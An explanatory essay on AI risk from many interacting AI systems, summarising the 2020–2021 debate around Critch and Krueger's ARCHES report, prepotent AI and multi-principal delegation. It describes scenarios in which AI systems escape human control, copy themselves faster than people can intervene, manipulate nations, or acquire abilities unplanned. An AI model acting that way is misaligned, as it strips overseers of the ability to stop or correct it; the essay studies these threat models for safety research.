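# Delegation among many people and many AI systems, and the 2021 debate on multipolar failure

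## What is the disagreement about, and what does a reader need to know first?

Multipolar failure, in writing on the risks of AI, means a catastrophe that grows out of the dealings of many AI-assisted companies or states with one another, where no single one of them is the cause. In 2020 and 2021 a small group of researchers argued in public over whether such a catastrophe could come about even if every AI system involved faithfully served the people it worked for. The claim in dispute is a conditional:

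> If each AI system tries to do what its principal wants, and the humans in charge are competent, humanity does not lose control through competition among many AI systems.

A principal is the person or institution on whose behalf an AI system acts, such as a shopper with a purchasing assistant, a defence ministry, or the board of a company whose chief executive is an AI system. Losing control means that people can no longer stop or redirect what the AI systems are doing. This could end in extinction, which is the outcome that Andrew Critch, whose stories set off the main exchange, writes about. Critch uses "existential risk" only for the risk of extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did most to popularise the term, also includes futures in which people survive but have permanently lost most of what they could have achieved. The claim covers both outcomes, since people might live for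 a long time after losing control.

Critch thinks AI systems could together drive humanity to extinction even if each serves its own principal well, because they have different principals or because nobody designed them to interact well. He thinks this is more likely than an extinction that starts from a failure to align individual systems. Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and Carl Shulman replied that the outcomes in his stories require AI systems that fail their own users. They defended something close to the claim above, though none of them stated it so absolutely.

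Before the exchange, some people in the field had taken for granted that solving the alignment problem would prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. One blogger, in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), admitted to never having questioned this assumption and guessed that it was fairly widespread. The blogger also quotes the report that opened the debate, in which Critch and David Krueger call the alignment problem "the first and simplest prerequisite" for safely bringing highly intelligent AI into human society. The participants agreed that alignment matters but disagreed about how much danger is left once somebody has achieved it.

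### What "competent" has to cover

A good deal depends on the word "competent". If it is broad enough, the claim becomes true by definition, because perfectly competent people never let anything go irreversibly wrong. To be worth testing, the word has to come apart into abilities that people might or might not have:

- The humans are informed. They know where the competition is taking them, and they know it early enough for the knowledge to be of use.
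- The humans are able to act. Their AI systems still obey them, they have the legal and physical means to change course, and changing course does not cost them something they cannot live without.
- The humans are able to reach agreements with rivals. They can settle on terms, check that the others keep to them, and do something about those who don't.

Suppose a dozen farms pump water from the same underground reservoir, and each is run by a manager who sincerely tries to do what the owner wants. The owners are informed if they know that the water level is falling. They are able to act if their managers can shut the pumps on request without ruining the farms. They are able to reach agreements if all twelve can settle on a quota and catch anyone who secretly exceeds it. An owner can easily have some of these abilities and lack the others. For example, if an owner knows the level is falling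 and has her own pump shut off when there is no agreement, she mostly leaves more water for her neighbours to pump.

How much the two sides disagree depends on what "competent" means. If it includes the ability to reach agreements, Critch could grant most of the claim, because the competitors in his stories could avoid the bad outcome by striking a bargain. He worries that people are on course to miss that bargain. If "competent" means only that the humans are well informed and firmly in charge of their own systems, he would deny the claim.

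### What it means for an AI system to be aligned

The first half of the claim rests on a definition from Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (7 April 2018). An AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Other people have used "alignment" more broadly, to include the problem of working out what is good for humanity. To distinguish his narrower meaning, Christiano has also called it "intent alignment", for instance in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk. His stock example there of a misaligned system is one that works at cross purposes to humanity because its goal is a long-run future with a lot of paperclips.

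Christiano models alignment on a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. The assistant may still misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realising that H would mind. Christiano even allows that an aligned system could build an unaligned one while trying to build an aligned one. These mistakes don't count against the assistant's alignment, because Christiano uses "aligned" to describe motives, not knowledge or ability. Learning everything about H would therefore make the assistant better at helping but no more aligned.

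In his example, A buys apples for H because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. A is still aligned, because its goal is "whatever H wants" and buying apples was a mistaken guess at how to achieve it. An aligned system would also handle its own uncertainty the way H would like. It would decide whether to ask about the fruit by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be, though it could get this decision wrong too.

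A system that tries to help people must still understand at least that they do not want to be killed or robbed of everything they own. Christiano thinks a sophisticated system should learn these facts early.

He calls the definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and he finds "what H wants" even more troublesome. The definition also refers to only one human, H. It is much less clear what "aligned" should mean when many humans want different things, or when many AI systems have a combined effect that nobody intended. So Critch and Krueger preferred to speak of delegation and to sort it by the number of humans and the number of AI systems.

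An aligned system can be wrong, so the first half of the disputed claim does not guarantee good advice. If an aligned system sincerely tells a government that an automated missile defence is safe, and it isn't, then the government is not informed in the sense set out above. An honest error like this breaks the condition that "the humans are informed", so a disaster that came from it would not refute the claim, though it would show that the condition is harder to meet than it sounds.

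Researchers commonly divide alignment failures into two kinds. Outer misalignment is a fault in the objective that people give the system, so the system pursues an objective that is not what they wanted. For example, a farm owner who pays the manager by the crate gets many crates of watery tomatoes. Inner misalignment is a gap between the objective and what the system ends up trying to do. The FAQ entry *What is outer alignment?* describes the inner problem as ensuring that an AI ends up trying to accomplish the objective that people specified. Christiano uses evolution to warn against equating a system's motives with the objective behind its training. Natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but humans do not try to maximise it. They want food, company, sex and many other things, and they use contraception.

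Both kinds are failures of intent alignment, since in both the system is not trying to do what its principal wants. The crate-counting manager can look a lot like the assistant who bought apples, because each delivers the wrong goods. But the assistant goes back for oranges after learning of the error, while the manager already knew the tomatoes were poor and keeps growing them as long as the pay depends on the number of crates.

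Aligning a system may also require extra training and testing, or make it work more slowly than an unaligned one. Researchers call this extra cost or loss of performance the alignment tax. Suppose a loyal farm manager telephones the owner before every large decision, and the calls take up one working day in twenty. The tax is then 5 per cent of the manager's time (an invented figure), and a rival farm whose manager never calls has that time for other work. If the tax is zero, nobody has a commercial reason to prefer the unaligned system. If it is above zero, there are broadly two ways to respond. Technical research can reduce the tax, and laws or agreements can ensure that competitors bear it too.

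### How many powers, and how fast

The word "multipolar" comes from the study of international relations, and its meaning varies a little between writers on AI. In the post that contains his stories, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch uses "multipolar" for scenarios with multiple AI-enabled superpowers and "unipolar" for scenarios with just one. LessWrong's glossary entry *Multipolar Scenarios* has a looser definition, requiring only that no single AI or agent takes over the world, and cites Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as a place where the idea appears. In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft from a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, the question is whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future.

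These definitions differ in what is counted. On Critch's definition, a world is unipolar if one government runs a million AI systems and has no serious rival. His definition is the useful one for the disputed claim because competition takes place between powers, and the powers in his stories are companies and countries, along with the software that acts for them. A world is therefore multipolar when several AI-enabled powers coexist, and unipolar when one of them dominates. The valley is multipolar while it has twelve farms, and would become unipolar if one estate bought all the land.

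"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from being one technology among others to transforming the world. A slow takeoff lasts years, as institutions adopt one system after another and have some chance to notice what is happening. A fast takeoff lasts months or less. If the valley's reservoir emptied in a single summer instead of sinking by a hand's breadth each year, the owners would have the same reasons to agree on a quota but less time to do it.

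Speed and polarity are separate questions, so there are four combinations. Critch lays them out in a table but writes only about the two multipolar ones, covering the slow stories in the first part of his post and the fast ones in the second. He asks readers not to give speed too much weight.

### The exchange, in order

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, usually shortened to ARCHES, is a report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger that relates twenty-nine directions of AI research to existential risk. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, announced it in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”*, dated 30 May 2020. Critch also presented its argument that year on a Future of Life Institute podcast.

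Critch posted "Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety" on 19 November 2020, according to his page on the web forum LessWrong. He stressed the value of work on applications with several stakeholders and several agents but, as he later noted, gave no concrete scenario of extinction. He gave such scenarios in a later post, on 31 March 2021. In the best known, the "production web", automated companies trade with one another and eventually need no humans. Thomas Krendl Gilbert contributed to the ideas behind this later post and answered questions about it under the name tkgilbert.

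Christiano published his own story, "Another (outer) alignment failure story", on 7 April 2021, a week after Critch's. Discussion had already begun in the comments on Critch's post, and it soon spread to the comments on Christiano's. On 14 April, Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter published an issue on plausible stories of how humanity might fail to avert an existential catastrophe. Most of the arguments on both sides come from the comments on the two posts, where people wrote quickly, asked one another what they meant, and sometimes changed their wording from one reply to the next.

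When the report came out, Critch was a research scientist at CHAI and Krueger was a machine learning researcher at Mila in Montreal. Christiano had left OpenAI in January 2021 and, at the time of the debate, was about to announce the Alignment Research Center. Kosoy worked on the mathematical theory of alignment with support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Shulman was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

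## How does counting the humans and the AI systems change the problem?

Christiano's definition of alignment has one human in it and one AI system. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, start from delegation instead, which happens whenever people who want something done hand responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. They sort cases of delegation by two numbers, and always give the number of humans first. A principal (their word is "stakeholder") may share a system with other principals or have several systems to itself, so there are four kinds. The valley with its reservoir can illustrate all of them if AI systems take over from the farm managers:

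- **Single/single delegation.** One owner hands her farm to one AI manager. She wants good tomatoes and a reservoir that lasts, and the problem is to get the manager to pursue both.
- **Single/multi delegation.** The same owner has separate AI systems for selling, planting and pumping. The selling system signs a large contract, the planting system switches to a thirstier crop to fill it, and the pumping system draws more water to keep the crop alive. Each does its own job well, and the owner's water runs low.
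- **Multi/single delegation.** All twelve owners appoint one AI system to share out the water. It can't just do "what the owner wants", because the owners with the most land want a quota by acreage and the others want equal shares.
- **Multi/multi delegation.** Each owner has her own AI manager, and all twelve managers pump from the same reservoir. Every manager may serve its owner faithfully while the water runs out.

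The 2021 debate is about multi/multi delegation. In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch says that "safety" usually means preventing acute accidents, such as a self-driving car crash. Preventing extinction seems to him partly a matter of safety in that sense and partly more like ethics, by which he means principles that let many agents work together without spoiling things for one another.

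### What counts as one human, and what counts as one system

The valley example shows why Critch and Krueger mostly avoid the word "alignment". With twelve owners and twelve managers, "aligned" could mean that every manager is aligned with its own owner, or that the managers together do what the owners together want, whereas "delegation" implies neither. The managers could meet the first standard and fail the second.

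They also want arguments that don't depend on AI systems having beliefs or desires. Their term "AI system" covers any collection of automated decision-making units, from a simple tool to a society of machines, and they treat the humans as the ones who act. This keeps the taxonomy usable for many kinds of technology. It also means the taxonomy can't settle the dispute by itself, because Christiano's definition is about what a system is *trying* to do, and two multi/multi disasters can look the same from outside even if only one involved systems that were trying to help their users.

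An institution counts as a single human if it is united and organised enough for an AI system to model it as one person. They consider it an open research question when this condition holds. A married couple who own a farm are one principal as long as they give the manager consistent orders. If they disagree about whether to sell the land, the manager has two principals, even though the manager hasn't changed. Companies and governments, which are the principals in Critch's later stories, can split in the same way.

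Critch and Krueger count AI systems by what they call operational separation. The sensors, processors and actuators (the parts that act on the world) within a unit exchange a lot of information with each other and relatively little with other units. The pump and its water gauge are parts of one system, while the pumping system and the selling system are separate if they only exchange a short message every hour. Critch and Krueger think that describing everything on the farm as a single agent, though possible, would hide the difficult part, which is dividing the work between the units and deciding how much freedom each should have.

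### Comprehension, instruction and control

Critch and Krueger argue that successful delegation rests on three human abilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. An owner who comprehends her manager can predict, before she asks for a bigger harvest, that it will respond by pumping more. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do, through code, training data, typed requests or any other channel. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction have failed, for example by shutting the system down or dismantling it. Critch and Krueger class shutting a system down as control, though it could also count as an instruction, because it overrides all other instructions.

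These abilities do not simply carry over from one system to many. A hospital can cope if one doctor stays home sick, but not if all of them do. Similarly, a shutdown procedure that is safe for each AI system might be disastrous when people apply it to all of them at once. Shutting down only most of the systems could also be dangerous, which Critch and Krueger compare to a pilot taking off while the air traffic controllers are on strike. Comprehension changes too. In the valley, an owner who wants to know how fast the reservoir will fall has to understand her neighbours' managers as well as her own, and the neighbours may think she has no right to.

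Three abilities and four kinds of delegation make a grid of twelve cells. Critch and Krueger place their twenty-nine directions of research in it as follows, with the number in each cell and what some of the work would do:

| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5, including ways to inspect a system's inner workings | 3, including ways for a system to learn a person's preferences | 4, including systems that do not resist correction | 12 |
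| Single/multi | 4, including readable messages between AI systems | 4, including ways to keep a purpose intact in the systems that an AI system creates | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1: privacy for the people who oversee a system | 3, including plans that people with different values can accept | 1: a share for each party in running or stopping the system | 5 |
| Multi/multi | 1: capacity oversight criteria | 1: social contract learning | 2: reimplementation security and human-compatible equilibria | 4 |

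The number of directions in a cell does not measure the cell's importance. If a direction would help in several cells, Critch and Krueger list it under the earliest one. They also decline to rank the directions, though Critch published a ranking of research areas later that year. The single/multi cell is empty because they describe problems of control there but leave it to others to find projects that would address them.

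One multi/multi direction, *capacity oversight criteria*, would state what resources a developer would need to build AI that humanity cannot stop, so that outsiders know which developers to register and audit. American farming rules already use similar thresholds, such as those for output, land area or fuel storage. However, developers might settle just below a published threshold, as drivers settle near the speed limit. Another direction, *social contract learning*, would get AI systems to respect the unwritten terms on which people and institutions live together. For example, when two self-driving cars meet, each has to respect the other while protecting its own passenger well enough to keep the customer, and the cars together have to avoid causing traffic jams.

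*Reimplementation security* would prevent one principal from altering a system in a way that endangers everybody else. On the farms, this might mean a manager whose water quota the owner cannot secretly switch off. Work on *human-compatible equilibria* would look for economic and social roles in which nobody has much reason to replace a human with an AI system. Critch and Krueger describe a business owner, Alice, who pays a search-ranking firm to lay out her blog. When she falls behind her competitors, she lets the firm choose the headlines too, and eventually it writes the posts, all at her request. People may lose such roles because they are slower than software, make worse decisions, or have minds that cannot be inspected the way a program can.

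### AI that nobody can stop

The report's main new concept is prepotence. An AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no group of humans could stop or reverse the transformation, *even if everyone in the group agreed that they should*. Changing the character of the transformation does not count as stopping it. The definition also covers systems that become prepotent only after deployment.

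The condition about agreement distinguishes people who have not agreed to stop a system from people who could not stop it even if they agreed. If all twelve owners agreed to stop pumping, the pumps would stop that afternoon. The owners lack only an agreement, so the pumps are not prepotent even on the small scale of the valley, however low the water gets. With prepotent AI, an agreement would come too late. Prepotence is still slightly weaker than the loss of control in the disputed claim, because people who cannot stop a prepotent system might be able to channel its effects.

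An AI system would not need to be superintelligent to be prepotent. By "superintelligence" Bostrom means an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and Critch and Krueger think that less could be enough. They suggest three sorts of ability:

- outdoing the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers in new research;
- copying itself and using up physical resources too fast for civilisation to intervene;
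- manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources.

They compare the copying case to a virus, which can destroy a large animal without being more intelligent than it in any natural sense. The virus only has to get past the animal's immune system.

Prepotent AI could be good for people, so Critch and Krueger use human survival to separate acceptable cases from unacceptable ones. They call prepotent AI *misaligned* if its deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. They chose this threshold because people who disagree about most things can agree that such an outcome would be bad. Rohin Shah similarly argued in the Alignment Newsletter that research on "provably beneficial" AI has to define "beneficial", while some ways of preventing extinction do not require that definition.

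If AI systems took over the Earth and kept a few thousand people alive in misery, they would not be misaligned in this sense, although humanity would have lost control in the sense of the disputed claim. The threshold concerns outcomes, not motives, so a collection of AI systems could be misaligned in Critch and Krueger's sense even if each system in it is aligned in Christiano's. Much of the dispute between the two sides is over whether this can happen.

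Critch and Krueger also use the term "extinctive" AI for prepotent systems that lead humanity to extinction although humanity could have prevented it at every point along the way. They say that this may be a very important consideration but do not pursue it, partly because they expect prepotent AI to be unsurvivable by default. Some later arguments about whether people would act in time belong in this category.

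They expect the worst by default because of what they call the Human Fragility Argument. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures and air pressures, whereas machines can already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Most possible states of the Earth would kill everyone. If people deployed prepotent AI without trying to make it safe, it would therefore probably bring about one of these states, much as an arbitrarily generated planet would probably be uninhabitable.

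The argument covers only AI that nobody has tried to make safe, and Critch and Krueger accept that coordinated effort would lower the risk by some unknown amount. The argument is weaker when applied to AI systems that each serve a human who needs to breathe. It would then have to include an explanation of why those humans' wishes for breathable air don't govern what the systems do collectively.

### A danger that no single team built

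Critch and Krueger classify the ways humanity might deploy misaligned prepotent AI by asking about its developers. If no single team was primarily responsible for building it, they call this *uncoordinated development*, or type 1a. If one team was, they ask whether it failed to recognise the danger, lost control of the technology or released it on purpose.

In their example, Group A runs an AI system that manages an online service for developing machine learning software. The system is not prepotent because it lacks one key cognitive ability. Group B then publishes an open-source algorithm, which Group A's system discovers and uses to acquire the missing ability. Nobody planned this combination, so nobody has tried to make it safe. Some people in both groups may have seen the danger and kept working because their local incentives favoured it, as countries keep emitting carbon.

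The example shows how a situation can arise for which neither group is responsible, but it is weaker evidence that intent alignment would not help. If Group A's system were trying to do what Group A wants, it might well have asked before giving itself such an ability.

Type 2b, *economic displacement of humans*, is a social condition that makes such a deployment more likely. AI systems have displaced most people from the economy, leaving them no power to bid for the survival of the species. Mass unemployment would be bleak but would not by itself threaten human survival, so Critch and Krueger describe a more extreme case. Idealistic founders set up autonomous corporations to make finance, manufacturing or supply chains more efficient or transparent. Other autonomous corporations move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the rest with raw materials. If some combination of these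 corporations can sustain and expand an economy without humans, people have nothing left to trade and lose the influence that trade gave them.

The machine economy as a whole could then be prepotent, and its waste or resource use would by default endanger people. Critch and Krueger say people might avoid this danger if the leading corporations coordinated to give them something like social assistance and environmental protection, for reasons that do not depend on what humans produce. They class this economy as uncoordinated development too, because no single decision-maker deployed it.

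This passage outlines the production web a year before the 2021 debate. It relies heavily on trade as the source of human influence. But the people who own the corporations can give them orders, and governments can tax them or close them down, even if no one works there anymore. The danger follows only if these powers also fail or go unused, and Critch and Krueger do not explain in this passage how that would happen.

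### Why one system would soon become many

Critch and Krueger doubt that powerful AI would remain a single system with a single principal. If it did, none of this would matter much. A powerful system gains principals when outsiders demand a share in controlling it, or when its creators disagree about how to use it, which they may never have discussed if they did not expect to succeed. The number of systems grows when the creators sell copies, or when other research groups see what the system can do and reproduce it. The *multiplicity thesis* is that incentives for such changes will likely exist soon after people learn to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system.

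The history of chatbots fits the thesis well. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year Google, Anthropic and Baidu had released similar chatbots. But these were consumer products, and none was close to prepotent. A company with a nearly prepotent system might keep it as a private advantage, or a government might forbid its sale. The thesis also covers only incentives and gives no figure for "soon".

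The length of the delay matters a great deal. If the leader can use a short head start to become dominant before the copies arrive, the world becomes unipolar. Otherwise, people need ways to manage many systems almost as soon as they have learned to manage one.

Research on single systems can therefore both help and harm. What researchers learn about single/single delegation should help them understand the other kinds. But if a breakthrough leads companies to release many AI systems that each serve a different principal well, nobody will have designed those systems with their effects on one another in mind. Critch and Krueger add that such a breakthrough might make competing developers more willing to deploy what they have, and that society can't learn from a premature deployment if it causes extinction.

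They also set out an optimistic and a pessimistic view of whether people would cope. On the optimistic view, people who have powerful single/single systems will use ordinary, non-technical means to coordinate, and will either never build prepotent AI or keep it safe. One precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against the chemicals known as CFCs. Countries signed it in 1987, fourteen years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Another is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has no formal hierarchy and governs the internet's basic protocols by "rough consensus and running code".

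Neither precedent is very close. Rivals may need far less than fourteen years to copy an AI system. A computer network that departs from the common protocols mostly cuts itself off, so the agreement needs little enforcement, whereas a farmer who exceeds her quota gets more water.

The pessimistic view is that people will struggle to coordinate unless someone has prepared technical solutions for multi/multi delegation in advance. Critch and Krueger's main example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices that largely reversed within the hour. They attribute it to the algorithmic trading systems of competing firms. They argue that if AI lets algorithms interact in more ways, unexpected interactions could have much larger effects. They also cite the First World War, in which military tactics lagged behind weapons such as the machine gun and casualties reached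 unprecedented numbers. Finally, they ask readers to imagine that in ten years half of humanity can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also increase.

The flash crash shows that systems working for different owners can produce a result that few of those owners wanted. The market recovered, so the crash does not show that people cannot recover from such a result. The war is a better example of lasting harm from technology that obeyed its users. A machine gun fires where the gunner points it, but the leaders judged badly and could not settle their quarrel, so in the terms of the disputed claim, the humans were incompetent and their tools were obedient.

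Critch and Krueger leave open which of the two views is right, and make what they call a value judgement that it is wise to think in technical detail about multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. They say pessimism is most useful when it helps prevent the predicted outcome. Someone who thinks the optimistic view is more likely can still accept their judgement, as long as the preparation does little harm. But it might do harm, because methods that help AI systems cooperate with one another while leaving humans out could speed up the economic displacement that Critch and Krueger fear.

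## Which problems appear only when there are several principals or several systems?

Suppose researchers had completely solved single/single delegation, so that anyone could have an AI system that tries to do exactly what she wants and is good at it. People would still want different things from a system they shared, and would still interfere with one another if each had their own. Some of these problems are simple enough to work out by hand.

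### Sharing one system

Economists describe what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes she likes more. If she doesn't know what will happen, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results to get her expected utility. A single/single system only has to make one such number as large as possible. With two principals there are two numbers, and raising one often lowers the other.

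Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half of it and 0 from none. The robot can give everything to Alice, give everything to Bob, or split the cake. A policy is a plan for what the robot will do in every situation, and it is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both principals. All three divisions are Pareto optimal, but throwing the cake away is not, because both would prefer a split.

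Pareto optimality therefore rules out waste but allows favouritism. To choose among the Pareto-optimal policies, the principals can give each person a weight and have the robot maximise the weighted sum

$$w_1U_1 + w_2U_2,$$

where the weights are at least zero and add up to 1. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if the principals have the same beliefs, maximising a sum of this kind with fixed weights yields a Pareto-optimal policy, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximises such a sum for some weights. If Alice's weight is $w$, giving her the whole cake scores $30w$, giving it to Bob scores $30(1-w)$, and splitting it scores 20. The robot splits the cake when $w$ is between one third and two thirds. Outside that range, the person with more weight gets all of it. Alice and Bob now have to bargain over a single number, but nothing in the mathematics tells them which number is fair.

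In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) use a slightly stricter definition, under which a policy is Pareto-optimal only if any change that helps one principal hurts another. If Bob's weight is zero, a robot that gives Alice the cake and also breaks Bob's window for no reason still maximises the weighted sum. But this policy isn't Pareto-optimal under the stricter definition, because sparing the window would help Bob without hurting Alice. The match between weights and Pareto-optimal policies holds for Critch's looser definition, and it holds for the stricter one if both weights are above zero.

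### Principals who expect different things

Now suppose Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. But if it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet. Critch proves that no robot can carry out the bet by maximising a sum with fixed weights. Whatever the weights are, at least one of them expects 20 or less.

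The weights have to move, and it is easy to see how. Before anyone has seen the cake, the weighted total is

$$\sum_{c}\big[\,w_1P_1(c)\,U_1(a_c) + w_2P_2(c)\,U_2(a_c)\,\big],$$

where $c$ is the colour, $P_1(c)$ and $P_2(c)$ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob give it, and $a_c$ is what the robot does on seeing it. The robot can choose $a_c$ separately for each colour, so it should make the bracket for the colour it actually sees as large as possible. In that bracket, each principal's weight is multiplied by the probability that she or he gave to what happened.

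Critch's theorem extends this to a long series of observations and actions. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are starting weights for which, at every step $i$, it chooses the action $a$ (or a lottery over actions) that maximises

$$w_1P_1(o_{\le i}\mid a_{<i})\,E_1[U_1\mid h_i,a] + w_2P_2(o_{\le i}\mid a_{<i})\,E_2[U_2\mid h_i,a].$$

$o_{\le i}$ stands for everything the system has observed so far, $a_{<i}$ for its earlier actions, and $h_i$ for both together. $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the expected utilities under each principal's own beliefs, assuming the system keeps to the same policy afterwards. So the system judges what is good for Alice by Alice's beliefs, and it shifts priority towards whoever better predicts what it observes.

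If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, the new weights are in the ratio

$$0.5\times0.9 : 0.5\times0.1 = 0.45 : 0.05 = 9 : 1.$$

The weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. A second, independent observation with the same probabilities would change the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's to 81 to 1 if Alice was right again, or back to 1 to 1 if Bob was right.

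Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind and put it on a grid with two goal squares, one for each principal. Principal 1 believed that every move succeeds, and principal 2 believed that one move in five fails. In the first run, moves always succeeded, and the agent headed for principal 2's goal, then turned towards principal 1's after eight moves. Eight successes in a row had a probability of 1 under principal 1's beliefs but only $0.8^8$, or about 0.17, under principal 2's, so the ratio of the weights had moved about sixfold in principal 1's favour. In the second run, moves could fail, and the first one did. Principal 1 had thought this impossible, so her weight fell to zero.

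A weight of zero stays at zero, because multiplying it by anything still gives zero. If the valley's owners shared such a system, an owner who was certain that the reservoir could not fall below some mark would permanently lose all say over the water once it did. She would have agreed to this in advance only because she was sure it would never happen.

A principal that loses its bets may also want to back out. Desai and colleagues ran 100 simulations from each position to estimate what the losing principal, Principal 2, would expect at each step. Its expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. A shared system therefore depends on an agreement that still holds after one side has lost. The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, Bob may have seen evidence that Alice hasn't, and Critch leaves open how they should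 trade information for influence.

He studied the problem because he wanted shared systems to be attractive. If two nations cannot agree on what a joint system should do, each may build its own and rush the safety work to stay ahead of the other. Critch and Krueger share this aim in their report and see a second advantage in joint control. One group might accept a risk to the public to advance its political agenda, but a partner that would bear the risk without sharing the agenda has reason to object. They also warn that companies sharing control of a system could use it to collude, which antitrust law exists partly to prevent.

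### Why people might mislead their own system

So far we have assumed that the robot knows everyone's utility function. In reality it would have to learn what people want from what they say and do. An assistance game models this situation with a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing her utility function at first. With one human, the two share a goal, so she has every reason to teach the robot well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies what changes when the robot serves several humans and tries to maximise the sum of their utilities.

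Even if everyone chooses honestly, a robot may not learn which option is best for the group. Suppose Alice values three options at 0.51, 0.49 and 0, and Bob values the same options at 0, 0.49 and 0.51. The middle option is best for them together, with a total value of 0.98 against 0.51 for either of the others. But if each of them always picks their favourite, the robot never sees anyone choose the middle option and has no reason to think it is popular. This problem doesn't arise with a single human, whose favourite is all the robot needs to know. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, with several humans, a robot that watches perfectly consistent people and then commits to an option will in some cases lose value in proportion to how long it runs.

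People also have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a system sets a weekly pumping quota for two farms by averaging the owners' requests, which can range from 0 to 100 hours. Alice wants 40 and Bob wants 70, so honest requests give 55. Bob can get 70 by asking for 2 × 70 − 40 = 100. If Alice anticipates this, she asks for 0, and the quota is 50. Neither owner can then get a quota closer to what they want by changing their own request. Bob is worse off than if both had been honest, and the requests reveal almost nothing about what the owners want, because any two owners who wanted quotas on opposite sides of 50 would end up making the same requests.

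With three owners, the system could fix this particular case by adopting the middle request. Nobody would then gain by exaggerating, because each owner has one ideal quota and dislikes other quotas more the further they are from it. But no rule works for every kind of preference. As *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) recounts, Alan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that a voting rule with three or more possible outcomes is open to strategic voting unless it makes one voter a dictator. This means that in some situation some voter does better by misreporting what she wants, not that lying usually helps.

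A system that learns from several people's demonstrations is also a voting rule, with their behaviour as the ballots. Fickinger and colleagues apply Gibbard's theorem to the case in which people care little about the demonstration itself and mostly about what the system does afterwards. If the system's rule involves no randomness, the only ways to ensure that nobody ever gains by misleading it are to limit it to two possible courses of action or to let one person decide. Better intent alignment would not help, because the system is already trying to do what is best for the group and the members are misleading it.

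They also simulated a person who demonstrated her tastes to a robot on a small grid with three kinds of features, of which she cared about the first two. Her honest demonstration served her best when the robot's other principal cared only about the first kind, but a misleading one served her better when the other principal cared only about the third. In a follow-up that December, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration for a common family of learning methods, so nobody can count on manipulation being too hard to compute. Their real-world example is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 to learn conversation from its users. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day, partly by sending it extreme messages.

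As a remedy, the follow-up proposes learning from behaviour that has real consequences for the person. Suppose three people vote on three options, the option with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. Alice values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two voters choose her second and third favourites. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second favourite, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she lies. But if she votes by using an option, and using it matters to her as much as the result, honesty gives her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying gives her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she tells the truth. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that this change cuts the share of possible preferences that can make lying worthwhile from one third to one ninth.

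In the valley, the system could let each owner run her own pump for a season and observe how much water she uses. An owner who pumped far more than she wanted would drown her tomatoes, so she has a reason not to exaggerate. The method is less useful for rare or irreversible decisions, such as whether to go to war, because people can't show how much they would mind the outcome by trying it first.

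### One language model, many people

Chatbot developers already face the problem of combining many people's preferences on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers, developers fit a scoring function to the annotators' choices, and training pushes the model towards answers with high scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this training as a preference aggregation system, with a social choice rule (a rule for turning many people's preferences into one decision) implicit in the formula that training optimises. Training compresses many people's preferences into a single behaviour, and there may be no uniquely correct set of preferences for it to discover.

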